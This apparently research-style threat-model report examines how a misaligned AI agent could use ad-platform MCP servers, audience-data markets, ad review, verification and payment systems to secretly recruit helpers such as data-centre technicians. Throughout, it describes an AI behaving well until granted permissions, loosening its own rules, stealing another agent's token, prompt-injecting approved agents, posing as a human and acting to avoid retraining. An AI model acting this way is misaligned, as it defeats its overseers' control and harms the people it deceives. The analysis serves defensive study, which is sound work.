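The FTC has dealt with location brokers one company at a time. In 2024 it announced settlements with X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla that restricted their sale of data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship. Those restrictions don't cover visits to an ordinary data centre. Mobilewalla also had to stop collecting data from advertising auctions for any purpose except bidding in them, which addresses the problem of losing bidders keeping people's data, but only for that company.

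The orders don't prevent theft either. Hackers announced the Gravy Analytics break-in about a month after the FTC announced its settlement with the company.

In December 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule that would have covered many more brokers. Any broker that sold people's credit histories, credit scores, debt payments or income would have counted as a credit bureau under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It could then have sold this data only for purposes the Act permits, which include deciding whether to lend to someone but not ordinary marketing. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

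This would have been the federal measure most likely to affect the agent in Ohio, at least if it wanted to find technicians with debts. A marketing company couldn't have bought that information for a mailing, so the agent would have had to invent a loan or a job application. This might have worked, but the false reason would have been on file under the company's name, where an auditor or employee could have found it.

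### Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers both the seller and the buyer of personal data. Any company that holds personal data needs a legal ground for doing so, such as the person's consent. It normally can't use the data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. If the marketing company were in Germany, it would be responsible for the list its agent had bought, even if nobody at the company had approved the order.

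European regulators have had trouble applying these rules to brokers. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe enforcement as mostly case by case, with no systematic oversight, because regulators struggle to see what brokers do. Some legal scholars argue that the brokers' business model is incompatible with the GDPR, yet six years after the law took effect, a broker gave journalists data on the movements of millions of phones in Germany as a free sample. Some academics have suggested that Europe copy California's register, but it has no equivalent.

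The EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from using profiles based on especially sensitive information, such as health, religion or political opinions, to target advertisements, and from using any profile to target them at children. In 2024, after questions from the European Commission, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target EU users by the groups they had joined, which might have revealed such information. But jobs, skills and debts don't count as especially sensitive, so an AI could still target an advertisement at, for example, data-centre technicians in Frankfurt.

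The EU has had stricter rules for political advertisements since October 2025. Advertisers can target them online only with data that people have provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising, which rules out data from brokers. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect, so an AI that wanted to turn voters there against a law on AI couldn't openly buy them from either company. It could try to disguise them, for example as invitations to take a survey about jobs, and the platforms would have to recognise them as political.

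## What AI agents can already do in advertising and data markets

None of the laws above stops a company from letting an AI agent buy its advertising. Since late 2025, several of the largest platforms have made this easier by building official connections for agents, and some companies that sell audience data have done the same.

Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). A platform provides a program called an MCP server, which offers agents a list of tools. If a shop owner asks how last week's advertisements did, the agent might use one tool to find the shop's account and another to fetch the results. Without MCP, developers would need separate code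 to connect each agent to each platform.

### Permission to read and permission to change

An agent with permission to read an advertising account can see its campaigns, what they cost and how many people responded. An agent with permission to change the account can also write advertisements, choose who sees them and spend the owner's money. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (2026), a guide for marketers by Bhavin M., calls read access "a convenience" and write access "a delegation."

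According to the social network X's documentation, the person connecting an agent can grant it "ads.read", "ads.write" or both, and the agent can't change a campaign without "ads.write". The agent then gets an access token, a code that proves it has permission. The token expires after about two hours, but the person can also let the agent's software renew it without another sign-in, so one approval can cover a lot of later work.

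Even read-only access to advertising data could help a misaligned AI. An agent at a marketing company could study years of other people's campaigns and learn which appeals got the most responses from which age groups. It could then use those appeals in emails, although some may have seemed more effective than they were because of how the platform chose who saw them.

### Meta's server

Meta launched its ads MCP server on 29 April 2026 as an open beta that let advertisers connect Claude or ChatGPT to their accounts. On 16 July, Levitan and Patel (2026) announced in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that any developer with a registered Meta app could build the connection into their own software. To connect an agent, a person signs in with a Facebook account and approves the permissions, according to Meta's *Get started* (2026).

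The agent can then create, edit and delete campaigns. Meta's *Ad creation and management* (2026) also lists tools for making custom and lookalike audiences, and for adding people to a list by uploading hashed personal data. Meta's *A/B tests and conversion lift studies* (2026) describes tools that let an agent compare versions of an advertisement or measure how much a campaign changed what people did. Meta is releasing the tools gradually, so some accounts may not have all of them yet. An agent with the full set could use most of the targeting and testing methods described earlier.

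Anything an agent creates starts paused. Before the agent activates it, the AI client (the application the agent runs in) asks a person to confirm. This should catch many honest mistakes, but a developer who wanted campaigns to run overnight could presumably write a client that didn't ask. X also starts campaigns paused, but the permission that lets an agent create a campaign also lets it activate one.

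An agent could also change a campaign that is already running. Meta reviews an advertisement again if its wording or targeting changes, but not if its budget increases, according to Meta's *Best Practices* (2024).

The owner of an ad account can set rules for what an agent may do there, such as letting it read results but not change budgets, campaigns or advertisements. Owners originally had to set these rules separately for each account, but developers can now set them for many accounts at once. Levitan and Patel suggest that a company could start by giving an agent read-only access or making it ask for approval, then give it more freedom as confidence grows.

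That approach works for an agent whose faults show up early, but a misaligned agent with some foresight could behave well until it had the permissions it wanted. Rules about types of action also don't separate good purposes from bad ones. An agent that is allowed to create audiences can create one of past tent buyers or one of data-centre technicians. And if a company let the same agent maintain the software that sets the rules, the agent might be able to loosen them.

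Official connections may also make automated activity look less suspicious. Less than two months before Meta's launch, advertisers were reporting unexplained account bans. Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta Ads AI Connectors, App Usage Drops, and More* presumes that unapproved AI tools were the cause. Now that Meta officially supports agents, software running an account is a much weaker sign that something is wrong.

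### What the other platforms allow

Google, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat and X also have official servers. Google released its server in October 2025, and Amazon opened a public beta in February 2026. MediaPost's *X Launches Advertiser MCP, Enables Third-Party AI* (2026) reports that X followed in August 2026. *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026) explains that an agent can use Amazon's server to extend a campaign to another country from a single instruction. TikTok offers about 400 tools and advertises complete campaigns "without human intervention at every step".

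Three of the platforms are more cautious and let agents read data but not change it. Google offers only three tools, all read-only. Microsoft Advertising's *AI Max for Search and other product news for August 2026* (2026) describes a read-only server, and so does Snap's *Ads MCP*, although Snap plans to add write access.

| Platform | What an agent can do through the server | What someone must supply to connect it |
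|---|---|---|
| Meta | Create and change campaigns, audiences and tests | A Facebook login with access to an ad account |
| Google | Read accounts and results | A Google Cloud project with access to the advertising system, and sign-in credentials |
| Amazon | Create, change and delete campaigns, change account settings and read billing data | Active credentials as an Amazon Ads partner |
| TikTok | Create and change campaigns and audiences | A TikTok for Business account, but no developer credentials |
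| Microsoft Advertising | Read and audit campaigns | An advertising account |
| Snap | Read campaigns and results | An administrator's approval of the agent, then authorisation by each person who uses it |
| X | Create and change campaigns and audiences | A registered app, a login with access to an ad account, and a way to pay |

Google's read-only MCP server may not stop an agent from changing ad campaigns. Advertisers can also change Google campaigns by writing code, and Google offers an AI assistant that will write that code for them. An agent that can run code could therefore get around this limit if its employer had given it credentials that allow changes.

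The platforms are also adding tools quickly. An earlier version of X's documentation listed 23 tools, none of them for custom audiences, while the current version lists 74, including some for custom audiences. If Microsoft allowed agents to make changes, they could use LinkedIn profiles to target people by employer, industry, job function and seniority, as its advertisers already can.

### Finding and using audience data

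Meta's server gives an agent access to Meta's own audiences and any lists the agent uploads. The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets agents deal with many sellers of data and advertising space. It launched in October 2025 with six companies, including Yahoo and the ad exchange PubMatic.

AdCP defines the requests that agents and sellers exchange. An agent can search for "signals", meaning data about audiences, and activate one to make it available for targeting. Other requests let it find and buy advertising space and get a report on how the campaign ran. An agent could use these requests alone to go from a description of likely tent buyers to a running advertisement. The standard also covers accounts and billing.

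A standard's existence is weak evidence that many companies use it. IAB Tech Lab's separate register of advertising agents had only 10 active entries in March 2026, all using MCP.

LiveRamp, a company that matches records about the same people across different businesses, already has a large network of data sellers. In October 2025, LiveRamp (2025) announced that customers could connect AI agents to its tools for matching records, building audience segments and sending those segments to advertising platforms. It also added AI search to its marketplace of other companies' segments, and a tool that builds a segment from a description in ordinary language.

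These tools can help buyers search large collections of segments. The Markup found hundreds of thousands of overlapping segments on Xandr. A person would struggle to compare them all, but an agent could search them for anything connected with data centres. Better search doesn't make the labels more accurate, though, and an agent might just find a badly made segment faster.

LiveRamp also controls who can use its systems. The October tools are for its customers, and as of March 2026 it let only a limited number of outside companies run agents directly on the infrastructure connected to its identity data.

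To find a particular engineer's phone number, an agent would need a data broker's lookup service or a people-search site rather than an audience segment. Both existed long before MCP, and an agent that can fill in a web form and pay could use them much as a person does.

An agent may not need a data broker if the company using it keeps good records. Snowflake, which stores data for other businesses, says in Levitan and Patel's announcement that it is helping marketers connect their customer and sales data to Meta's server so that agents can find valuable audiences. An agent with full access to such a database could already have the names, contact details and purchases of everyone who had dealt with the company that owns it.

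### One campaign from contract to results

Suppose the camping shop hires the marketing company in Ohio, and the company's agent runs a tent sale on Facebook.

| Stage | What the agent does | What a person or company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Nothing | A contract, and access to the shop's ad account |
| Connecting | Finds the accounts and Facebook pages it can use | An employee's login and approval, and Meta's review of the marketing company's app if it uses its own |
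| Choosing an audience | Uploads past customers' hashed email addresses and creates a lookalike audience | The customer list, and the customers' consent |
| Preparing the advertisements | Writes two versions and sets up a paused campaign | A budget |
| Going live | Activates the campaign | Meta's approval of the advertisements, an employee's confirmation and a way to pay |
| Running the campaign | Compares the two versions and moves money to the better one | Nothing new, unless the account's rules require approval |

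People supply almost everything needed for the first advertisement, including the login, customer list and payment method. The agent can then reuse these for the next campaign. On Meta, however, a substantial change to a campaign can restart what the company calls the learning phase, which typically lasts until 50 people have responded as the advertiser wanted. An agent that kept adjusting its advertisements could therefore make them perform worse.

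### An agent that misuses its employer's access

Suppose the marketing company's agent is secretly trying to get a technician to do an odd job in a data centre. Its account, contract, authorisation and money are all genuine. It could add an advertisement for weekend work to the camping shop's account and aim it at people interested in IT.

This would be a poor disguise, because the shop's owner might wonder why a tent seller was recruiting technicians, and outsiders could find the advertisement in Meta's public ad library. The agent would do better at a recruitment firm, where nobody would be surprised by an advertisement for data-centre technicians and applicants would send their CVs. Their work histories would probably be more useful to the agent than anything a broker could sell it.

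The agent wouldn't need much money. Microsoft Advertising gives the example of Conversios, an agency that uses its server to audit more than 120 accounts. If an agent could change 120 accounts that each spent $100 a day, 1 per cent of their total spending would be $120 a day. At $6 per thousand views, this would pay for 20,000 views a day, enough to search for a willing helper in a large group. The agent would still have to put the advertisement in a client's account, where the client could see it.

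Before MCP, an agent could already operate an advertising platform through its website or by writing code. MCP makes it quicker for a company to give an agent control, so more companies will probably do it. It also helps a careful company supervise the agent better, because the company can block whole types of action and check a log of changes to its account. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026) lists this log among the server's functions.

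People take much longer to check an agent's work than the agent takes to do it. AdManage, a company that tested Meta's server, reported that the server found all 270 advertisements in an account in 2.4 seconds, faster than anyone could properly check them. Some companies still require human review. The property website Realtor.com, for example, uses agents to plan campaigns but has people check everything before it goes live.

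The official tools may be safer for a company that does this than letting an agent click around a website. But if a company gives its agent full access and rarely checks on it, the agent can already use the profiles behind Meta's advertising without seeing them, which makes this half of the second premise true for that agent.

### An agent that nobody sponsors

An AI that had copied itself to a rented server would start with no employer, contract or advertising account. Meta and TikTok don't require developer credentials, but the AI would still need an account it could sign in to and a way to pay. Amazon's server has a tool for creating accounts, but only partners that already have credentials can use it.

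The servers would therefore help this AI little. They mainly save people from writing code to connect an agent, and an AI able to escape its developers could presumably write that code itself.

Google has made new connections to its advertising system harder to set up. Since August 2026 it has been phasing in a rule that people must use a passkey, a sign-in credential usually stored on a device, to create new long-lasting tokens. Codes sent by text message no longer work for this step, PPC Land reports, and Google may take seven days to fully trust a new passkey, according to Search Engine Land. But existing tokens still work, and the rule exempts service accounts, which companies use for automated tasks. The rule would hinder an AI trying to set up its own access, but not an agent that already has it.

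An AI without a sponsor might do better to exploit the access another agent already has. It could steal that agent's token, and the platform would treat it as the approved agent until someone noticed and cancelled the access. It could also try to steer an approved agent through prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or document that it reads. Snap warns advertisers about this risk. The AI could plant text telling a marketing company's agent to add certain people to an audience, or to send the AI a customer list.

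The agent might ignore the instructions or lack the permissions to carry them out. But if it carried them out, the outside AI wouldn't need its own account or money. Every company that lets an agent change its advertising account creates another possible target, and this probably helps an AI without a sponsor more than direct access to the servers would.

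## Identity checks, ad review and payment trails as barriers

If an AI took over an approved agent's access, the account's owner would already have passed the platform's checks, but an AI that opened its own account would have to pass them itself. The platform might ask it to identify itself, would review its advertisements, and would need a way to charge for them. Platforms and banks built these barriers mainly to stop fraud, so most of the evidence about them comes from scams.

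### Proving who the advertiser is

Advertiser verification checks an advertiser's identity using documents, business records or payment details. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers. By 2025 it had verified more than 90 per cent of them, according to the Reuters stories reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Google doesn't always verify an advertiser's identity before their first campaign. *Advertiser verification*, its guide to the process, explains that Google notifies advertisers when they need to verify. It selects some because their behaviour looks suspicious, they sell something like financial services, or they use features that people often misuse. It pauses some accounts until the advertiser finishes. It may also repeat the check after a big change, such as new billing details, and the new check could expose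 someone who had taken over a verified account.

Verification also creates a public record. The advertiser's name and location appear with its advertisements, and anyone can look up its earlier names, what it advertised, and when and where the advertisements ran.

Meta verifies advertisers according to risk. In an announcement about its anti-scam tools, Meta (2026) said it may require verification depending on where an advertisement will appear, whether the advertiser has broken rules before, and how easily that type of advertisement can be abused. It wants verified advertisers to bring in 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent in March. The rest would come from businesses it considers low-risk, such as a local ice cream shop.

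The share of revenue that comes from verified advertisers makes the programme sound more complete than it is. In November 2026 a Meta policy director said that half of the company's advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). That half can account for a larger share of revenue because big advertisers spend far more than small ones. But an AI looking for one willing technician would need only a small budget, so the share of advertisers is the more relevant figure.

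Cost is one reason Meta hasn't verified every advertiser. Reuters reported that the company had estimated verification would cost about $2 billion, and that it expected to lose up to 4.8 per cent of its revenue by blocking advertisers who stayed unverified. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other tools.

Political advertisements face stricter rules. After Russian advertisers posed as American activists during the 2016 election, Facebook began requiring an identity document and a confirmed US address for political advertisements in the United States. Google's *About verification* describes a separate check for election advertisements in certain countries. These rules apply only to political and election advertisements, so they wouldn't affect an AI offering technicians weekend work.

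### Where verification is compulsory

Taiwan has gone furthest in requiring verification, and the best figures on what it achieves come from there. A 2023 law made platforms verify anyone advertising financial products, and in 2024 regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers. They told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied.

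Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29 per cent in Taiwan and in Singapore, which has a similar rule. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96 per cent over a year, and those impersonating someone by 94 per cent. The ministry's figures cover only these two kinds of scam, and they include the effects of software that scans Meta's advertisements for fraud and a website where citizens can report it. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to the effect of identity checks alone, though Meta had an interest in finding that they do little.

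In Taiwan, some advertisers still broke the rules after verifying their identity. One analysis by Meta found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. That is a large difference, but verified advertisers still produced a substantial amount of it.

The checks also moved some of the harm elsewhere. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta's staff concluded that unless verification applied everywhere, the company would mostly be relocating scams.

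That is a serious weakness against scammers, who can take money from people in Canada as easily as from people in Taiwan. It matters less against an AI that needs to reach specific people, such as the twelve engineers who are about to retrain it. If they all live in Taiwan, showing the ad to more people in Canada doesn't help the AI. A national rule could therefore protect a particular group of people better than the scam figures suggest.

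Other countries have narrower rules. For advertisements delivered to Thailand, Meta makes advertisers who meet its risk criteria verify who benefits from an advertisement and who pays for it, and then displays both (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). For advertisements about investments in India, advertisers must show that they are registered with the securities regulator. Exempt advertisers can verify their identity or business instead (Meta, 2025, *Verification and transparency requirements for advertisers targeting users in India*).

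Naming the person who benefits from an ad is better than naming only the account holder, because the two can differ. But the form records only what the advertiser declares. If an AI agent secretly used a recruitment firm's account, the form would list the firm as both beneficiary and payer without anyone at the firm having lied.

### How Meta's ad review treats likely fraud

Ad review normally starts with software that checks an ad against the platform's rules. If the software rejects it, the advertiser can usually ask for another review, which may involve a person. Google requires some suspended advertisers to verify their identity before they can appeal. The platform keeps a record of the ad, the decision and any earlier violations.

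According to internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025, Meta projected in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning ones with clear signs of fraud.

According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its software put the chance of fraud at 95 per cent or more. Below that level, it charged likely scammers more to win auctions for ad space.

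Suppose the software accurately estimates that each of 1,000 advertisers has a 90 per cent chance of being a fraudster. About 900 of them are fraudsters, but Meta bans none because its threshold is 95 per cent. That threshold makes sense only if wrongly banning an honest business is about 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster stay. Meta may see it that way, since it loses a customer whether the advertiser it bans is honest or fraudulent, but the people the fraudsters cheat would probably choose a lower threshold.

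Stone said that tests after the price increase showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower revenue. However, a price penalty works on scammers because it reduces their profit, so it might not deter an AI that wanted a technician's help more than it wanted money.

Meta was also slow to ban advertisers it had already flagged. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, and some big spenders were flagged more than 500 times. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, though Stone said this was not a hard limit.

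Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He said the 10 per cent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive", and that Meta had later found that the true figure was lower because many of the advertisements were legitimate. He declined to give the new figure. He also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months.

Meta has since announced that it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. This total is not comparable with the estimate of 15 billion a day, which counts each time someone saw an advertisement, and one advertisement can have many thousands of viewers. Both of Meta's figures cover only the scam advertisements it found, so they cannot be used to work out how many it missed.

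Reuters reported on a second set of documents in December 2025, which suggests that much of the problem is a lack of effort. Meta calculated that 19 per cent of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Meta was still trying to reduce scams everywhere.

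For the same investigation, the reporter Jeff Horwitz placed advertisements asking people whether they wanted to earn 10 per cent a week on their money. He bought them through outside agencies, and told the agencies that they broke Meta's rules. The advertisements went live within about 20 minutes, reached more than 20,000 people in a week, and brought dozens of enquiries. Meta's software had also offered to write more tempting versions. But Meta would not let him advertise in Taiwan or Singapore, where verification was compulsory.

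This was one small test through unusually lenient channels, and an earlier advertisement he placed without such help was quickly shut down. The test is better evidence that the barriers have gaps than that they usually fail. Meta put some of the agencies under review after Reuters asked about them.

### Lawsuits and new rules in 2026

Since the Reuters stories, American plaintiffs have sued to hold Meta responsible for scam advertisements on its platforms. On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to do so, after Santa Clara County, California, had brought a similar case. Rhode Island alleges that Meta used its data about account holders to help advertisers find the people most likely to respond to fraud (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*).

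The allegation is consistent with an earlier Reuters report that people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because Meta's software treated the click as a sign of interest. The same process could help an AI find technicians who respond to odd job offers, although clicking on an advertisement takes much less commitment than agreeing to break an employer's rules.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, reported that three Americans who said they had lost money to scams had brought a similar claim. They allege that Meta helped to create, place and target the advertisements. Section 230, an American law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, but it might not protect a platform that helped make an advertisement.

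Courts have yet to settle whether Meta is liable for scam ads on its platforms. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Section 230 doesn't give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost, *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, 2026). In another case, Meta has argued that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping every misleading ad from users (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). A federal judge in California called Meta's arguments "very compelling" in a case about fraudsters who had impersonated two financial professionals (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*).

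Congress could require identity checks directly. In February 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego's office announced the SCAM Act, which he and Senator Bernie Moreno had introduced. According to Biometric Update's *Bipartisan bill to tackle social media scam ads introduced in US Senate*, platforms would have to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers before running their ads, such as asking for government identification or proof that a business legally exists. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could act against platforms that failed to address fraud. The bill had not passed by October, when Resistbot's petition *Congress* sought support for it.

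The European Union is close to adopting rules that give platforms a financial reason to remove fraudulent content. Banks will have to refund customers who are tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. A platform that was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it will be liable to the bank for the refund, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Companies that advertise financial services on the largest platforms will also have to show those platforms that they are legally allowed to offer the services.

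These laws would make it harder for an AI to advertise under a false name, but they are all designed for cases where a victim has lost money or a product needs a licence. If an AI persuaded a technician to leave a server running, there might be no loss for a bank to refund and no complaint for the platform to act on.

### What a public ad library reveals

An ad library is a searchable public database of the advertisements on a platform. Meta introduced one in 2018, and Google followed. Ad libraries make narrow targeting less private, because even an advertisement aimed at a single engineer should appear where anyone can find it.

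Such an advertisement would be hard to find in the library, because someone would have to know which company or words to search for, and an honest-looking job advertisement would be one among many. An AI system could search much faster than a person, so a data-centre company could use one to monitor the library for advertisements that mention its sites or seem aimed at its staff. The company would still have to decide which recruiters had an ulterior motive.

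An ad library's reliability also depends on the company that runs it. Reuters reported that Japanese regulators used Meta's library to check for scams. Meta's staff found out which words and celebrities people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. The documents described the aim as making problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later used the method in other countries.

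Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. Their removal did benefit people in Japan. But regulators were using the library's search results as a sample of everything on the platform, and Meta's removals made that sample less representative. Outsiders who find nothing suspicious in the library should therefore be cautious about concluding that nothing suspicious ran. Japan did not go on to require verification.

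### A lawful advertisement with a hidden aim

Suppose an AI agent working for a recruitment firm places an advertisement for weekend maintenance work in data centres. The firm and the jobs are real, and the pay is as stated. The agent's secret purpose is to find a technician who might later do it a favour.

Ad reviewers would be right to pass this advertisement under their own standards, because it makes no false claims, promotes no banned product and breaks no rules. An honest recruiter could show an identical advertisement to the same people. Stricter rules based only on the advertisement and its audience would therefore block both advertisements or neither.

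Some deceptive advertisements don't break a platform's rules. When police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23 per cent violated its policies. The rest violated the spirit of the rules but not the letter, including job advertisements from people falsely claiming to represent big technology companies. Since Meta's rules didn't cover these advertisements, they are unlikely to cover genuine job offers.

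A platform could look beyond the single advertisement and notice that one account keeps recruiting people with access to the same few buildings, or that applicants complain about strange requests. But job advertisements with hidden aims like this would presumably be very rare. Suppose there are 10 in every million, and a test catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 9 of the 10, along with about 10,000 innocent advertisements.

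The hidden aim may be easier to spot later, when the agent has to move from a lawful job to the favour it wants and may need to lie about who is asking or why. It would probably do so by email or phone, where the advertising platform cannot see it. The technician and their employer would then be better placed to notice something wrong than anyone who reviewed the advertisement.

### Following the money

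Banks in rich countries have to check the identity of anyone who opens an account. If the customer is a company, they normally also have to find out who owns or controls it. Each payment then creates a record of the amount, date and accounts involved, so even a platform that knows little about an advertiser can give investigators a card or account number to trace.

Intermediaries can make payments harder to trace. If an agency buys advertisements for many clients, the platform sees the agency's payment but may know nothing about the client behind it. A consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that several layers of agencies made the system impossible to police closely. Advertisers' paperwork could also be unreliable. Reuters tried to visit the listed headquarters of a company that had been one of Meta's 200 biggest advertisers and found that the address didn't exist.

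Meta forbids agencies to combine several advertisers in one ad account unless the agency meets certain requirements or Meta approves (Medina, 2026, *Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions*). This helps show which client an ad was for. But it also means that one agent working for 120 clients could have its activity spread over 120 accounts, with each client seeing only its own part.

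Platforms also often limit how much a new account can spend until it has a record of successful payments. This reduces the damage from a stolen card, but it would do little to stop an AI that had a modest aim and could work slowly. At $6 per thousand views, an account limited to $50 a day could still buy more than 8,000 views daily.

Banks can also limit spending. The new EU rules will let customers cap what they spend per payment or over a period, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). By default, an increase made by app or phone will take effect only after four hours. The delay gives a fraud victim time to reconsider, and it would give a company time to notice that its agent had asked for a higher limit. The European Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December 2026, and the rules will not apply until 21 months after they enter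 into force.

### Letting agents pay

Companies began launching payment schemes for AI agents in 2025. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a customer digitally signs a "mandate", a record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. Software can check that nobody has altered the mandate, which also serves as evidence if the customer later disputes the purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an approved agent a token to use in place of the customer's card number, so the payment network can recognise that an agent is paying.

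These schemes deal well with an agent that buys the wrong thing. If the camping shop authorised its agent to buy one tent for up to $300 and the agent bought a television, the mandate would show the mismatch.

Payment mandates suit advertising less well, because a platform usually charges a stored card after the advertisements have run, and one charge may cover dozens of them. If a shop authorised its agent to spend up to $3,000 a month on Facebook advertising, the agent could spend $30 on an advertisement for data-centre technicians and stay within the mandate. To catch this, the shop would have to approve individual campaigns or compare the bill with the advertisements it had asked for. A more detailed mandate would remove some of the convenience that makes people use agents.

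### Why scammers are an imperfect guide

Scammers and a misaligned AI could want different things from an advertising account, so the scale of fraud on Meta's platforms may not show that a capable AI would have no trouble getting past these barriers.

Account closures would be a much more serious obstacle to an AI that relies on one account than to a scammer who can replace lost ones. Suppose a platform detects and closes 10 per cent of dishonest accounts each week. A gang with 100 accounts loses about ten a week and can replace them if the other 90 bring in enough money. An AI that needed one account to last for 20 weeks, perhaps to win a technician's trust, would have only a 12 per cent chance of keeping it.

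Getting caught may also be a greater risk for a misaligned AI than for a scammer. A scammer whose account is closed is usually still free to open another. But if investigators traced an account to an AI system that its developers thought was under control, the developers might shut the system down or retrain it.

Other differences favour the AI. Scammers have to take people's money, and victims' complaints give platforms examples to train their software on. An AI might want only a reply to a job advertisement, and the person who replied might never feel cheated. It could also stop after finding one helper, while a scammer has to keep looking for victims.

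The figures on scams are therefore most relevant to an AI whose plan relies on many brief contacts and can tolerate losing accounts. They probably overstate how easily an AI could run a long, secret campaign under a false identity. They are much less informative about a truthful campaign from a genuine account, because hardly anyone would have reported one as a scam.

### A borrowed account and a false one

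The barriers therefore affect an agent with an employer very differently from an AI without a sponsor.

| Barrier | An agent that misuses its employer's account | An AI without a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser verification | The employer passes truthfully, and the record names the employer | It needs a false identity or someone else's, which a check may expose |
| Ad review | Passes a true and lawful advertisement | Passes the same advertisement, but may look harder at a new account |
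| Public ad library | A client or competitor might notice something odd | The advertisement appears under whatever name the AI used |
| Bank and card checks | The employer has already passed them | It needs control of an account that belongs to a person or company |
| Payment record | Shows a small extra cost that the employer could query | Leads to whoever owns the account |

Payment is probably the hardest of these barriers for an AI without a sponsor. Some platforms let people advertise before verifying their identity, but they still expect payment. The AI might earn money or recruit a person to pay, though that person would then know something about the AI and could report it.

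The agent with an employer passes most of the checks because its account and money are genuine. It lacks permission for this particular advertisement, but the platform has no way of knowing that. The client paying for the advertisement would know if someone showed it the list of advertisements the agent had placed.

### Giving agents an identity

One proposed response is to make agents identify themselves. Each agent would carry a digital credential showing which system it is, which person or company is responsible for it, and what it is allowed to do. When the agent tried to open an account or place an order, the platform would check that a trusted organisation had issued the credential and had not cancelled it. The platform would then store the agent's identity with the order.

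A developer who connects an agent to Meta through an app may have to pass Business Verification, which checks the company, and App Review, which checks the app. Meta is dropping a further check on third-party apps and relying on these two, according to *Meta removes access verification for developers* (Hutchinson, 2026). These checks identify the business behind an app, but they don't necessarily reveal whether an employee or an agent wrote a particular advertisement, or which agent did.

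Agent credentials would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Suppose a client of the Ohio marketing company finds an advertisement for technicians in its account. Now, the company might have to work out whether an employee, an agent or an intruder put it there. If every action carried a credential, the company could identify the agent and search the other 119 accounts for anything else it had done. Being able to link an agent's actions across accounts is more valuable because the accounts Medina describes are separate.

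A credential would be less effective at preventing the advertisement, because the agent would present a valid one naming the marketing company as responsible, and the platform would accept the order. The permissions would have to be narrow enough to exclude the advertisement, such as permission to promote only tents. Somebody would have to write those limits for each client and keep them up to date.

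An AI without a sponsor is a harder case because it has no reason to admit that it is an AI. If a platform demanded credentials from agents but let people open accounts with a name and an email address, the AI would have an incentive to pose as a person. So the proposal works against such an AI only if the platform also verifies its human customers, as Taiwan requires. Verifying everyone would make small advertisers hand over more personal data, which could leak, and people without the right documents might lose access.

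Tying each agent to a responsible person also does nothing unless that person faces consequences. If a company had to answer for whatever its agent bought, it would have a reason to read the logs and restrict the agent's permissions. The credential should name someone with the power to switch the agent off. A junior employee who approved the agent two years earlier would meet the formal requirement, but might not know that it was still running.

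## Recommender systems and what control over them would give

A recommender system fills most of a social media feed with posts from friends and strangers rather than advertising. An AI that could influence which posts the system chose could reach people without buying ads or passing the identity checks and ad review that apply to advertisers.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, the recommender system first collects candidates, perhaps a few thousand posts out of the millions available. On X, some candidates come from accounts the person follows and others from a search of the whole platform, according to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), which accompanies the published code for X's main feed. xAI makes the Grok language models.

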